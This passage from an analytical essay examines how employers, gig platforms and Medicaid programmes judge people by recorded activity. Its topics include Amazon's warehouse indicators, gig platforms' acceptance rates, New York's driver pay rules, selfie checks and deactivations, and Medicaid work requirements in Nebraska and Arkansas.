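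Amazon appealed, and on 23 December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, reversed much of the decision. ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), a digest by the association of the EU's supreme administrative courts, reports that the court found all three indicators lawful because they did not exceed what Amazon's legitimate interests required. Keeping the indicators for 31 days without distinction was still a breach. The court reduced the fine to €15 million, which also covered faults that Amazon had not contested, such as poor security for its surveillance video.

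The CNIL and the court disagreed partly about what the indicators did. The CNIL said they constantly monitored interruptions, even very short ones. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring* reports that the court found the latency indicator covered only the moments just before and after scheduled breaks, and the idle indicator required more than ten minutes without a scan. On that description, someone who stops for five minutes in the middle of a shift triggers neither. The court also said the speed indicator was meant to find storage errors and did not force anyone to work at a particular pace.

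The ten-minute threshold protects ordinary pauses, and the court was right to give it weight. But the record can still be inaccurate, because a worker who spends twelve minutes helping an injured colleague appears idle. The fairness of the result depends on whether a manager asks why.

In the United States, Amazon had already relaxed its rule. Under its "time off task" policy, the company recorded every pause by warehouse workers, and some highly praised employees lost their jobs after one bad day. Kantor and Sundaram reported that in 2022 Amazon retired the term and told managers to look only into idle periods longer than 15 minutes. It made the change during a union drive in New York and after California regulated warehouse metrics.

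### Monitoring in 2026

Kantor and Sundaram found in 2022 that eight of the ten largest private employers in the US tracked the productivity of individual workers. The Associated Press (AP) reported in August 2026 that thousands of employers still used monitoring tools that spread during the pandemic. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a non-profit that helps workers organise, told the AP that many employers are open about their monitoring and involve staff in reviewing it, while others score and rank people without telling them.

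In October 2026 a coalition of research and labour organisations published *Bossware Comes to California*, which draws on the accounts of 25 workers in jobs from software engineering to cleaning. Lansing (2026), in *Are You Sure You’re Not Being Surveilled At Work?*, reports that some had lost their jobs and could not find out whom to appeal to. California had recently passed four laws on AI at work, one of which bars employers from relying on AI alone to dismiss workers, but the coalition considers them too limited. It wants employers, rather than algorithms, to make decisions about workers, and workers to have the right to appeal and to correct their data. The 25 accounts, gathered by campaigners, cannot show how common these practices are, but they do show that the problems extend well beyond warehouses.

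Some employers now also judge staff on whether they use AI. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told employees that questions about AI use would become part of their performance reviews. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that a Microsoft executive had asked managers to consider AI use when they assessed their teams. Employers can reasonably argue that new tools take time to learn and that busy people tend to put off learning them unless someone pushes.

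If an employer counts logins or prompts, an engineer who solves a problem in five minutes without AI scores lower than a colleague who spends an afternoon prompting a chatbot. Employees can also easily inflate the count, for instance by asking for summaries of emails they have already read. A mouse jiggler costs the employer almost nothing, but each pointless prompt uses computing power that the employer may be paying for. Late in 2025 Meta told staff that it would expect "AI-driven impact" from them in 2026, which is harder to measure but closer to what a company wants.

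### Does monitoring raise output?

Employers say monitoring lets them find people who do no work, reward those who do a lot, and judge both on results instead of impressions. Mac, Yelin and colleagues note in *Exposure to Workplace Surveillance among California Workers* that employers often cite the need to evaluate performance and the quality of work. Employers can also make monitoring a condition of flexible work. In 2022 New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority offered engineers and other staff one remote day a week if they accepted full-time productivity monitoring.

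*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid and colleagues, 2022) combined 94 samples with 23,461 people and found no evidence that monitoring improved performance. Monitoring increased stress, whatever form it took. Workers' attitudes were better when employers monitored openly and less invasively.

A second meta-analysis, by Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), combined 70 samples and reported correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and are zero when two things are unrelated.

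| Outcome | Correlation with electronic monitoring |
|---|---|
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as breaking rules | 0.09 |

These effects are small. If half of a workforce were monitored, a correlation of 0.11 would put the typical monitored worker at about the 59th percentile of stress among unmonitored workers. Some workers may still be badly affected, because the averages cover both mild monitoring, such as an occasional report, and severe monitoring, such as having to account for every trip to the toilet. Information Age's *AI 'supercharging' surveillance of Australian workers* (2026) quotes a union that described warehouse workers having panic attacks before going in to work.

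An average effect of zero on performance can likewise hide gains in some workplaces and losses in others. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to alert managers to suspicious transactions, comparing restaurants that had the software with those that had yet to install it. Theft fell, and revenue rose by about 7 percent, mostly because existing staff changed their behaviour. The software was not assigned at random, but the result is good evidence that monitoring can be profitable.

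Nagin and colleagues (2002) ran an experiment at a telephone fundraising company where callers earned more by reporting more pledges. The company phoned some donors back to check the pledges, and the researchers varied how often it appeared to do so. When checks seemed rarer, some callers reported more false pledges, but many others did not.

*The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) found that hiding some production lines from managers with curtains raised output by 10 to 15 percent at a Chinese mobile phone factory. The factory still counted the phones these workers made. Workers had known faster ways of doing their jobs, but had hidden them whenever a manager could see, to avoid having to explain themselves.

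The checks in the restaurants and at the fundraising company were for a specific kind of dishonesty, and a manager could establish what had happened by finding the missing money or calling the donor. Idle time is much weaker evidence, since a ten-minute gap in Ben's log does not show that he did anything wrong. The contract he read would be a better guide to whether he had worked. The three studies therefore support checking for fraud and counting finished work, but give little support to docking pay for gaps in keyboard activity, which none of them tested.

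Close monitoring may encourage the conduct it is meant to stop. In *Stripped of Agency*, Thiel and colleagues surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that those under monitoring were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions and work slowly on purpose. Because employers might simply monitor the people they distrust, the researchers also gave 200 other people a set of tasks and told half of them that they were under surveillance. That half cheated more. The researchers suggested that people who feel watched feel less responsible for their own behaviour. The experiment used a short task for strangers, not a real job, but its result fits the small positive correlation in the meta-analysis.

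Logs can help workers too. Law360 reported in 2023 that employers' lawyers thought tracking could help resolve wage disputes, while workers' advocates warned that it leads to underpayment. A log can help someone prove they were working at midnight, but if it leaves out phone calls, it can also help an employer argue that they worked less than they did.

Crossover's former supervisors said that its productivity gains were remarkable, and some probably were, given how much fraud they described. But part of these gains could come from leaving unpaid hours out of the calculation. If Kraemer worked 55 to 60 hours and ESW paid for 40, her output per paid hour was 38 to 50 percent higher than her output per hour worked. On the company's books, she would look far more productive than an equally fast worker who was paid for every hour.

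## Gig platforms' acceptance rates, engaged time and selfie checks

Ride-hailing and delivery platforms also openly leave hours out of the pay calculation. Uber and DoorDash, an American delivery company, pay mostly by the job, so drivers earn nothing while they wait for a request. Online time runs from logging in to logging off, while engaged time includes only the time between accepting a job and finishing it.

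The platforms also score how workers respond to offers. The acceptance rate is the share of offers a worker takes. The completion rate is the share of accepted jobs the worker finishes, and the cancellation rate is the share they drop. Customers rate workers out of five stars.

### What the scores decide

DoorDash's *Dasher Ratings Explained* lists the minimums a courier must meet to keep an account. Uber's (2026) terms for Uber Pro, its driver rewards programme, set minimums for staying in a higher tier.

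| | DoorDash, to keep the account | Uber in New York City, to keep a higher tier |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | No minimum | 75% |
| Accepted jobs dropped | At most 10% | At most 10% |
| Average customer rating | 4.2 | 4.75 |
| Lateness | Repeated lateness can cost the account | Not counted |

Both companies calculate the first two rows from a worker's last 100 offers or jobs. DoorDash averages the last 100 customer ratings and Uber the last 500. A DoorDash courier with otherwise perfect ratings could therefore get 20 one-star ratings in 100 and stay active. An Uber driver in New York with otherwise perfect ratings could keep a tier with 31 one-star ratings in 500. To reach that tier, the driver could have no more than 18, because entry requires an average of 4.85.

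The acceptance rate also works as an attention check, because on both platforms an offer that expires counts against the worker. A courier who misses an alert gets the same mark as one who declines an offer because the pay seems too low. DoorDash couriers can avoid this by pausing the app. Otherwise, the mark stays on their record until another 100 offers have come in.

DoorDash couriers can decline as many offers as they like without losing their accounts, but declining affects which offers they see next. DoorDash's *Overall Dasher Rating* explains how the company combines six measures, including acceptance, punctuality and the number of orders in the last 30 days, into Silver, Gold or Platinum status. Platinum couriers get priority on all offers, the best chance of seeing the highest-paying ones and, on average, the shortest waits. Under DoorDash's *New York City Dasher Rewards Program*,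 Platinum couriers can also book shifts six days ahead, compared with two days for Silver couriers. A courier who turns down badly paid orders is therefore likely to see fewer of the good ones, even if no algorithm tailors the pay in each offer.

Uber's rewards work similarly. In most of the United States, drivers in the Gold tier and above get more requests that nobody else can take, and 5 percent more for ordinary trips. Diamond drivers go to the front of the airport queue. Uber says elsewhere that drivers whose cancellation rate passes 10 percent lose these rewards immediately and recover them only when the rate falls to 4 percent. A driver with a clean record who cancelled 11 trips in a row would have to complete 96 trips to get back to 4 percent.

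DoorDash tries to filter out failures that are not the courier's fault. It discards ratings below five stars after long restaurant waits, extreme weather or system outages, and it excuses a dropped order in an emergency. Couriers can dispute a late delivery in the app. If the app won't accept a dispute, they can regain the option by completing more deliveries.

### California's guarantee for engaged time

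California voters approved Proposition 22 in 2020, and the state's Supreme Court upheld it in 2024, according to CalChamber Alert's *California Supreme Court Upholds Proposition 22* (2024). The measure classifies app-based drivers and couriers as independent contractors and guarantees them a minimum for engaged time. DoorDash's *Your Prop 22 Guide* gives the 2026 terms as 120 percent of the local minimum wage, plus 37 cents for each mile driven in engaged time. If the minimum wage is *w* and a person drives *m* miles in *E* engaged hours, the guarantee is

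1.2*wE* + $0.37*m*.

Suppose the minimum wage is $17 and a driver spends three hours of a nine-hour shift waiting. The guarantee of 120 percent of the minimum wage covers only the other six hours, so before mileage it is 1.2 × $17 × 6 = $122.40. Over the full shift, that is $13.60 an hour, or 80 percent of the minimum wage.

| Share of the shift spent waiting | Guarantee per hour online, before mileage |
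|---|---|
| None | $20.40 |
| One sixth | $17.00 |
| One third | $13.60 |
| One half | $10.20 |

The driver falls below the minimum wage once waiting exceeds a sixth of the shift. Waiting usually exceeded that share when Californians voted on Prop 22. IVN's *What to know about gig worker pay before voting on Prop 22* put it at 28 to 33 percent of time on the apps.

The mileage payment also leaves out waiting time. If the same driver covers 120 miles and 90 of them are engaged, the payment is $33.30. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025) cites a report funded by Uber that estimated costs adding up to about 52 cents a mile for New York drivers who own their cars. At that rate the car costs $62.40 to run, so the driver pays the remaining $29.10 and keeps $93.30, or $10.37 an hour. Costs in California may well be lower. The Economic Policy Institute's *Comparing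 worker rights under AB5 and Proposition 22* records that, before the vote, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, put the guarantee at only $5.64 an hour, against a minimum wage of $13.

These figures are minimums, and drivers whose fares exceed them earn more. But Uber counts its 5 percent bonus towards any minimum earnings guarantee, so drivers whose pay is below the minimum even with the bonus gain nothing from it.

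Platforms have reasons not to pay each worker for time spent waiting. A worker could leave the app open at home and decline every offer, and a driver with two apps open may be waiting on one while working on the other. A company that paid for all online time would probably demand a high acceptance rate in return, and drivers would lose much of their freedom to refuse offers.

### New York's utilisation rate

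New York City sets minimum pay for Uber and Lyft drivers that covers waiting time, without checking whether any particular driver waited. Its Taxi and Limousine Commission takes an amount for the time and miles of each trip with a passenger and divides it by a utilisation rate, the share of all drivers' online time that they spend with a passenger. In the Commission's example, drivers are online for two million hours and have a passenger for one million, so the rate is 50 percent. The minimum payment for a trip worth $20 in time and miles is then $40.

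In June 2025 the Commission adopted separate rates for time (53.3 percent) and distance (68.5 percent). For an ordinary car, the minimum for a trip within the city became

(miles × $0.85) / 0.685 + (minutes × $0.351) / 0.533.

The 35.1 cents is implied by the Commission's sample trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes, which pays $29.07, made up of $9.31 for distance and $19.76 for time. Without the two divisions, it would pay about $16.90. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Driver Minimum Pay Rule Amendment* (2025) proposed a further change to the per-mile rate that summer, so current payments may differ.

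A driver who waits an average amount of time has a passenger for about 32 minutes of each hour online, and the time part of the formula pays that driver about $21 an hour. It pays about $15.80 to a driver who has a passenger for 24 minutes. Because the formula covers the average wait, a driver who waits longer than average still earns less per hour, but nobody gains by leaving the app open and declining every request.

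The utilisation rates are also the best available measure of unpaid time, because they come from the companies' trip records rather than a survey. They show that in the year to April 2024, New York drivers had no passenger for 46.7 percent of their online time and 31.5 percent of their miles. Both figures include driving to a pickup, which counts as engaged time in California.

### Why Uber and Lyft locked drivers out

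The Commission hoped the formula would make companies keep drivers busy, mainly by not signing up more than they needed. Under the rules in force until 2025, the Commission calculated the industry's actual utilisation rate each January. If the rate was at least 53 percent, companies could keep dividing by 58 percent for the following year. If it was lower, they had to divide by the actual rate, which meant paying drivers more.

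Suppose drivers spend 100,000 hours with passengers and 192,000 hours online. Utilisation is 52.1 percent, so a trip worth $20 before the division pays $38.40 the following year. If the companies log drivers out for 6,000 of the hours they would have spent waiting, and passengers take the same trips, utilisation rises to 53.8 percent and the trip pays $34.48. The companies avoid an 11 percent pay rise by removing about 3 percent of online hours.

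Uber and Lyft restricted access in this way in at least 2019 and 2024. The Commission says they had kept signing up new drivers and then shut out drivers who were partway through a shift. David Do, who chaired the Commission, testified that the main purpose was to "artificially inflate the utilization rate", according to citymeetings.nyc's *Driver lockouts and proposed rule changes* (2025). When one company locked drivers out, they tended to switch to the other's app in large numbers, which gave the second company a reason to do the same. amNewYork reported that the drivers' union said its members had lost up to 25 percent of their income, a figure that comes from drivers' own reports and describes the worst cases.

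The city's new rules took effect on 1 August 2025, according to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Driver Pay (High-Volume For-Hire Vehicles)* (2025). A company must give a driver 72 hours' notice before closing the app to them for a day. Once a driver has logged in, the company must keep the app open to them for 16 hours. Each breach carries a $500 fine. The Commission also stopped recalculating the utilisation rate automatically and based the new rates on the most recent 12 months without lockouts.

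Uber and Lyft objected that the rules interfered with how they run their businesses. Lyft warned that higher pay would raise fares, reduce demand and perhaps force it to remove drivers. The Commission replied that companies had made such predictions for almost seven years and that it had not seen enough evidence that they had come true.

Fixing the rate removes most of the reward for lockouts, but it also weakens the original incentive not to sign up too many drivers, because doing so no longer automatically raises what a company must pay. Drivers lose income from the extra waiting until the Commission changes the rate. Another gap in the new rules is that companies may still restrict a driver without notice for "excessive cancellation or non-acceptance of dispatches", so a driver can still lose access because of a low acceptance rate.

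### Selfie checks

Uber asks drivers and couriers to take selfies at unpredictable moments to check that the person who passed the background check has not rented the account to someone else. It compares each selfie with the profile photo it has verified. In an early description of the system, Uber said that if the photos do not match and the software detects glasses, it prompts the person to take them off and try again. Someone who fails can lose access to the account.

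Uber's *Understanding why drivers and delivery people can lose access to their accounts* lists failed selfie checks and expired documents as the most common reasons. Uber's *Colorado Deactivation and Suspension Policy* (2026) instead lists expired documents and background checks, so it is unclear how many workers lose access because of failed selfie checks. An honest worker can fail a check because of poor light or a changed appearance. Exam candidates have the same problem with face matching, but they are indoors, while a courier may have to take the photo on a dark street between deliveries.

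Uber said early on that the system had verified well over 99 percent of drivers and that most mismatches came from unclear profile photos. That doesn't show how many of the unverified drivers were impostors. If half a percent of New York's roughly 80,000 active drivers failed, that would be 400 people.

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier, began delivering for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019. He had continual trouble with the selfie checks, according to the Equality and Human Rights Commission's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*. Uber removed him in 2021, citing "continued mismatches", as Biometric Update's *Uber Eats settles driver's biometric ID verification discrimination case* reported. His union argued that the number of selfies Uber demanded amounted to racial harassment.

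Manjang brought a claim for indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation in October 2021. Uber asked the employment tribunal to throw it out, but the judge refused. *Uber Eats settles driver's facial recognition discrimination claim* (Moss, 2024) reported that the case was still at a preliminary stage when the two sides settled in March 2024 for an undisclosed sum. Uber did not admit liability and told the BBC that its checks keep users safe and include "robust human review". BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case* reported that Manjang had his account back and was still delivering for Uber Eats.

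Manjang's case settled, so no tribunal decided whether the software discriminates. Biometric Update's *Uber workers allege flawed face biometrics prompted their firing* described other British workers from ethnic minorities who said they had lost their accounts because of failed selfies and could not pay their rent. Uber said that a human reviews every account removal that follows a failed selfie. Human review helps only if reviewers are willing to overrule the software, and Duolingo's proctors at first upheld half of the false alerts planted in their work.

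### How many people lose their accounts, and how many get them back

The platforms describe deactivation as rare. Lebowitz (2026), in *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections*, reported the companies' figures for New York City. Instacart, a grocery delivery company, said it had deactivated about 5 percent of its workers in the past year, or around 600 people. Amazon gave a rate of 2.9 percent, or about 2,100 people, for those who deliver its parcels in their own cars. Uber said that fewer than 2 percent of its New York drivers were permanently deactivated in the first half of 2025, mostly over fraud and safety, according to Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers*.

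Ride-hailing companies in Chicago removed more than 30,000 drivers, and fewer than 4 percent returned, according to city data reported in *Rideshare Drivers Want a Fair Hearing Before Losing Their Jobs* (Walk-Morris, 2026). NBC Chicago reported that, over five years, only 3.7 percent of drivers who lost their ride-hailing licence got it back, a figure that a journalism centre at DePaul University obtained through a records request.

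In New York, by contrast, the Independent Drivers Guild, a workers' organisation partly funded by Uber, said more than 4,000 drivers had won reinstatement in one year, according to Documented's *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft’s ‘Unfair’ Driver Deactivation Practices*. The Guild was responding to a critical report based on 341 survey responses, which it suggested might be fraudulent, and both sides had an interest in their own figures.

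None of these figures measures how often the platforms wrongly shut people out. A 4 percent reinstatement rate could mean that nearly all the removals were justified, or that drivers had no workable way to appeal. Uber counts only permanent deactivations, so its figure omits anyone who was wrongly shut out for three weeks and then let back in. If the Guild's number is even roughly right, there are many such people. An independent reviewer could estimate the error rate much more accurately by re-examining a random sample of removals, including those that nobody appealed.

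Individual cases show how false failures can happen. Gregory Hardin, a Chicago driver with high ratings, told Walk-Morris that Uber flagged his account when he logged in from a new iPhone and deactivated it two weeks after he bought the phone. ABC7 Chicago's *Uber deactivation blunder* found that removals for allegedly false documents were rising in the city. A drivers' organiser said the disputed document was most often an insurance card, and that drivers had no way to prove it was real.

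An appeal can be slow for someone who lives on each week's earnings. Colorado drivers have 30 days to appeal to Uber, and Uber normally has 14 days to answer, so even a driver who wins can go two weeks without income from Uber. Drivers can send dashcam video or a police report, which helps more against a passenger's accusation than against a software flag whose basis they don't know.

### Reliability, safety and flexible hours

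The platforms defend their scores partly by saying they make service more reliable for customers. This is convincing for completion rates, because a courier who drops an accepted order leaves a customer waiting. Declining an offer does less harm because the order can go to another courier, although several refusals in a row will delay it. DoorDash sets no minimum acceptance rate for keeping an account, and Uber tells couriers they may decline any delivery. Both companies evidently think they can provide reliable service without removing couriers for declining offers.

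Safety is the strongest argument for quick deactivation. A platform that receives a credible report of assault cannot wait weeks to act. Lyft argues that accusers shouldn't have to testify at a hearing. Instacart and Uber raised other objections in an October 2026 lawsuit against a New York City law that would require notice, reasons and an independent appeal for delivery workers. Instacart said that even limited detail can let a worker identify the customer who complained, and Uber said that explaining its fraud findings would teach people how to avoid detection. A federal judge had already blocked a similar law for ride-hailing drivers in July, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law Requiring Notice Before Firing* (2026).

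These arguments justify suspending someone quickly and withholding an accuser's name, but they are a much weaker reason for secrecy about a failed selfie or a new phone, where there is no accuser to protect and the worker could often clear up the problem in minutes. Los Deliveristas Unidos, a group of New York couriers, argues that deactivation itself endangers people, because couriers who fear it ride faster. DoorDash says its delivery times allow for traffic and speed limits. Crash rates before and after a change in the lateness rules would be better evidence than either statement.

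Many workers use the flexibility that platforms advertise. New York's records show that the overwhelming majority of drivers work less than 12 hours a day, often with a long break between the morning and evening rush hours, a pattern few employers would allow. But workers are less free to take time off when their status depends on recent activity. DoorDash counts orders from the last 30 days, so a courier who takes two weeks off to care for a sick parent can come back to a lower status and longer unpaid waits.

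## Public benefits and health care that require proof of activity

Under a US law passed in 2025, people can lose their Medicaid coverage if they cannot show enough recent "community engagement", which mostly means work, study or volunteering. Medicaid is the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, and the states run it under federal rules.

The condition covers adults who get Medicaid because their state expanded the programme, as most states have. The Associated Press's *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026) puts their number at nearly 20 million, about one in 17 Americans, though many are exempt.

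### From 80 hours to a loss of coverage

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, explained the activity requirement in *Section 71119 of the “Working Families Tax Cut” Legislation, Public Law 119-21* (2025). To meet the requirement for a month, a person must work, volunteer or attend a work programme for at least 80 hours in total, or be enrolled in education at least half-time. Earning at least $580 in the month is also enough. That equals 80 hours at the federal minimum wage of $7.25, so someone paid $15 an hour meets the requirement after 39 hours, while a volunteer must do all 80.

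Exempt groups include pregnant women, people caring for a disabled person or a child aged 13 or under, and people who are "medically frail". Medical frailty covers serious or complex illness, disabling mental disorders and addiction.

The state must first try to verify activity or an exemption with data it already has, such as payroll records and medical claims, and may ask for documents only if that fails. A person with a steady job may therefore never notice the condition. Everyone else gets a notice and has 30 days from receiving it to prove activity or an exemption. People already enrolled stay covered during that time. If the state is still not satisfied, it checks whether the person qualifies for Medicaid in some other way. If not, it denies the application or ends the coverage, and the person can ask for a hearing.

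Many people without Medicaid can get a tax credit towards private insurance, but the law denies the credit to anyone who would have had Medicaid if they had met the condition. These people will often be uninsured unless an employer offers them coverage.

The law is stricter for applicants than for people who already have coverage. Applicants must show activity in the month before they apply, and a state may require up to three consecutive months. Enrollees must show at least one month of activity at any point since their last renewal. From 2027, renewals will come every six months instead of every twelve.

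This matters a great deal to people with irregular work. Suppose someone has a two-in-three chance of reaching the threshold each month, and one month does not affect the next.

| What the state asks for | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| Applicant: the month before | 67% |
| Applicant: all three months before | 30% |
| Enrollee: any one month in six | 99.9% |

If the monthly chance is *p*, the second row is *p*³ and the third is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁶. Real enrollees would do worse than the third row suggests, because someone who is out of work in January will often still be out of work in February. But the rows would probably stay in the same order, and that order is odd. A worker laid off in March who applies in May has no activity to show for April, and may have applied precisely because losing the job meant losing insurance.

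States can go further than the law requires. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reported that Arkansas, Idaho, Indiana and New Hampshire planned to look back over longer periods, and that Indiana and New Hampshire also planned to check every quarter.

### Nebraska's early start

Nebraska began applying the condition to new applicants on 1 May 2026, eight months before the federal deadline, and to existing enrollees whose renewals were due from 31 July. About 70,000 people have the kind of coverage it affects. Drew Gonshorowski, head of the state's Medicaid programme, told Tradeoffs in *Meet the Man Launching Trump's Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early* (2026) that the condition could help members towards economic stability, and asked "Why wait?" Nebraska also had a technical advantage because it owns its eligibility software, while many states depend on outside vendors to change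 theirs, according to Nebraska Public Media's *As Medicaid work requirements go into effect Friday*.

In *Medicaid Expansion Work Requirements*, the advocacy group Nebraska Appleseed counted 557 applications denied and 533 people dropped through August. News From The States had earlier reported Gonshorowski's estimate that about 200 people would lose coverage from 1 August, but that estimate and the count of 533 may not cover the same renewals.

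The state's health department considers the launch very successful. As NPR's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026) reported in November, a spokesperson said that 86 percent of affected applicants had passed or been exempt and that 93 percent of existing enrollees had kept their coverage. If that rate held, about 4,900 of the 70,000 would lose coverage by the time the state had checked everyone once. That is far fewer than the 25,000 people in Nebraska who could lose insurance under the new rules, according to CBS News, but renewals every six months will soon double the number of times people can fail.

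Most recorded losses were procedural, meaning people lost the benefit because paperwork was missing or late rather than because they were found ineligible. The percentages in the middle row come from Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026).

| | Applicants | Existing enrollees |
|---|---|---|
| Denied or dropped through August | 557 | 533 |
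| Share of these that were procedural | 84% | 92% |
| Share who passed, were exempt or kept coverage, according to the state | 86% | 93% |

Together, the first two rows imply about 960 procedural losses out of 1,090. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families, which opposes the condition, concludes that these people lost out because of red tape, not because they weren't working. The data don't establish this, because someone who has no job and no exemption has nothing to send in and would also appear in the records as missing paperwork.

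Some people lost coverage over paperwork before the condition existed. KFF's *A Closer Look at Nebraska* found that 53 percent of those who lost Medicaid in the state in September 2025 lost it for procedural reasons. That group was broader than the one now facing the condition, so the rise from 53 to 92 percent suggests that the condition had an effect but does not measure it exactly.

The true number of losses may also be higher than 1,090. The state turned away another 4,434 applicants for "any other reason" and has not said whether any of them had trouble proving activity. If one in ten did, the number of applicants denied because of the condition would rise by 80 percent.

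### Who passes without paperwork

The automatic check worked well for people with wages. Of the 2,449 enrollees Nebraska renewed because of their activities, 97 percent had met the $580 income test. Only about 70 qualified through volunteering, study or some other route, so in practice the condition is mostly a check of payroll records. People who are paid in cash, or who care for a relative who is not officially disabled, have to provide more proof than people with regular employers.

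Illness is harder to find in a database. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported that Nebraska had compiled a nearly 300-page index of diagnosis and procedure codes to identify people who are medically frail. A code appears only after a doctor has treated someone and billed for it. An applicant who has gone without insurance for years may be very ill but have no recent claims, which is probably one reason applicants failed twice as often as enrollees.

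Doctors diagnosed Eli McCreary of Omaha, 64, with kidney cancer in June. He already had diabetes and lung disease and had struggled with addiction for decades. He told NPR that a hospital phoned to say he was no longer insured and would have to pay for his appointments himself. When he called for help, he was told that he had not fulfilled his work requirement. He cancelled a CT scan and other tests. According to Nebraska Appleseed, his insurer eventually said the problem would be resolved because he had turned 65, but the lapse had delayed his care by more than two months. On his account, this was a clear false failure, because both the cancer and the addiction should have exempted him.

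The condition also frightened people it did not cover. A state employee told a blind mother in Lincoln, whom Nebraska Appleseed calls Jane, that she would lose Medicaid when her youngest child turned 14. She asked her doctor about removing a port she needed for daily infusions before her insurance ran out. After more than an hour on the phone, with her lawyer's help, she learned that the condition does not apply to her category of Medicaid, so no count of denials would include her. Her category did not appear on the website or on any letter the state could send her.

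Nebraska has been lenient in some respects. It activated hardship exceptions for counties hit by wildfires and storms, and for Dawson County, where a plant had closed, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Tracking Nebraska Implementation of H.R. 1 Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements*. Dawson County residents receive the exception automatically. The state also lets people declare their own activity or exemption in some circumstances. The Center's *The New Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Are Here* noted in May 2026 that 29 of 43 states planned to accept such declarations, but that CMS wanted states to verify them. Coverage losses elsewhere could therefore be heavier than Nebraska's.

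### The option to wait until July 2027

On 13 November 2026 the Trump administration offered states more time to enforce Medicaid work requirements. A state that accepts must still check who complies, but it does not have to deny or end anyone's coverage for failing to comply until July 2027 (Landi, 2026, *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months*). States have until 11 December to choose (Galewitz, 2026, *It’s the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid*).

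Casolo (2026) reported in *4 states planning to delay Medicaid work rules enforcement* that four states, including California and Connecticut, had said by 20 November that they would delay enforcing the rules. By the end of the month, the Associated Press counted about a dozen. Iowa, which was due to start on 1 December, declined the extra time. Others were still deciding. An executive at a company that helps run several states' Medicaid systems said some states were vulnerable because their computers were decades old.

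The delay gives states an unusual chance to measure false failures before they harm anyone. A state could list everyone it would have dropped in the spring, contact a few hundred of them, and find out how many were working or ill. The condition may not last that long, because Democrats take control of Congress in January and plan to repeal it, though the president could veto the repeal.

### What happened in Arkansas

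Arkansas tried a harsher version in 2018, under a federal waiver of the normal Medicaid rules. Starting in June, people aged 30 to 49 had to report 80 hours of activity every month unless the state's data already showed that they were working or exempt. At first they could report only through a website, which was offline every night. Anyone who missed three months in a calendar year lost coverage until the following January. More than 18,000 people had lost coverage by the end of the year.

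Benjamin Sommers, a health economist and doctor at Harvard, and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 low-income people by telephone and published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019. They compared Arkansans aged 30 to 49, the group facing the condition, with Arkansans of other ages and people in three other states. In the group facing the condition, the share without insurance rose from 10.5 percent in 2016 to 14.5 percent in 2018. Employment did not increase significantly compared with the other groups.

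The survey also suggested that the condition could change few people's behaviour, because more than 95 percent of those it was aimed at already met it or should have been exempt. A third had heard nothing about it. Because so few people actually failed to meet the condition, most of the recorded failures were probably false.

A follow-up in *Health Affairs* in 2020 again found no gain in employment. About half of the people who had lost Medicaid reported serious trouble with medical debt, and 56 percent had put off care because of the cost. Most of the coverage losses were reversed in 2019, after a court stopped the policy.

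The Arkansas results are good evidence, but they can't settle what will happen under the national condition. The Arkansas policy ran for less than a year, which gave enrollees little time to find jobs, and a survey of this size could miss a small effect. The national condition is also easier to meet, because enrollees in most states need to comply for only one month between renewals. The finding that most of the target group already complied is more likely to hold nationally. ABC News (2026) cited a KFF figure that about two-thirds of Nebraska's adult enrollees who are neither elderly nor disabled already work or attend school.

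### What supporters hope to achieve

Supporters want people who can work to do so, and think it unfair for taxpayers to insure those who choose not to. Nebraska's governor, Jim Pillen, said that welfare should be "a hand up, not a hand out". When CMS (2026) announced the detailed federal rule in June, it cited a government study which found that the condition could lift up to 2.9 million people out of poverty. Supporters also expect it to save the federal government money. Tradeoffs gives their figure as $325 billion over ten years, and the Associated Press gives $300 billion.

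Any reduction in poverty depends on people finding jobs they would not otherwise have taken, and the study's figure depends on whether jobs are available. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress on costs, reviewed the research in 2022 and found that conditions attached to cash welfare had raised employment substantially. It found no such effect from the Medicaid condition in Arkansas. One likely reason is that cash welfare programmes often funded help with job searches and childcare, while the Medicaid condition mainly requires proof of activity.

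The savings are more believable, but they are hard to reconcile with the other aims. The government saves money only when people leave Medicaid, and those who meet the condition stay. Some might leave because they found a job with insurance, which would be a success. But the CBO expects the policy to leave 5.3 million more people uninsured by 2034, according to KFF Health News' *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026). Spread over ten years and 5.3 million people, the projected saving of $325 billion is about $6,100 per person per year, a plausible price for health coverage. Most of the saving therefore looks like the cost of care that Medicaid would stop paying for.

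Running the checks also costs money, but far less than they save. Nebraska's documents show $8.2 million over two years for contractors working on this and other Medicaid changes, or about $117 for each person affected. The financial incentives are a bigger worry, because a state has to pay for the care of people it wrongly keeps on the rolls but not of people it wrongly drops.

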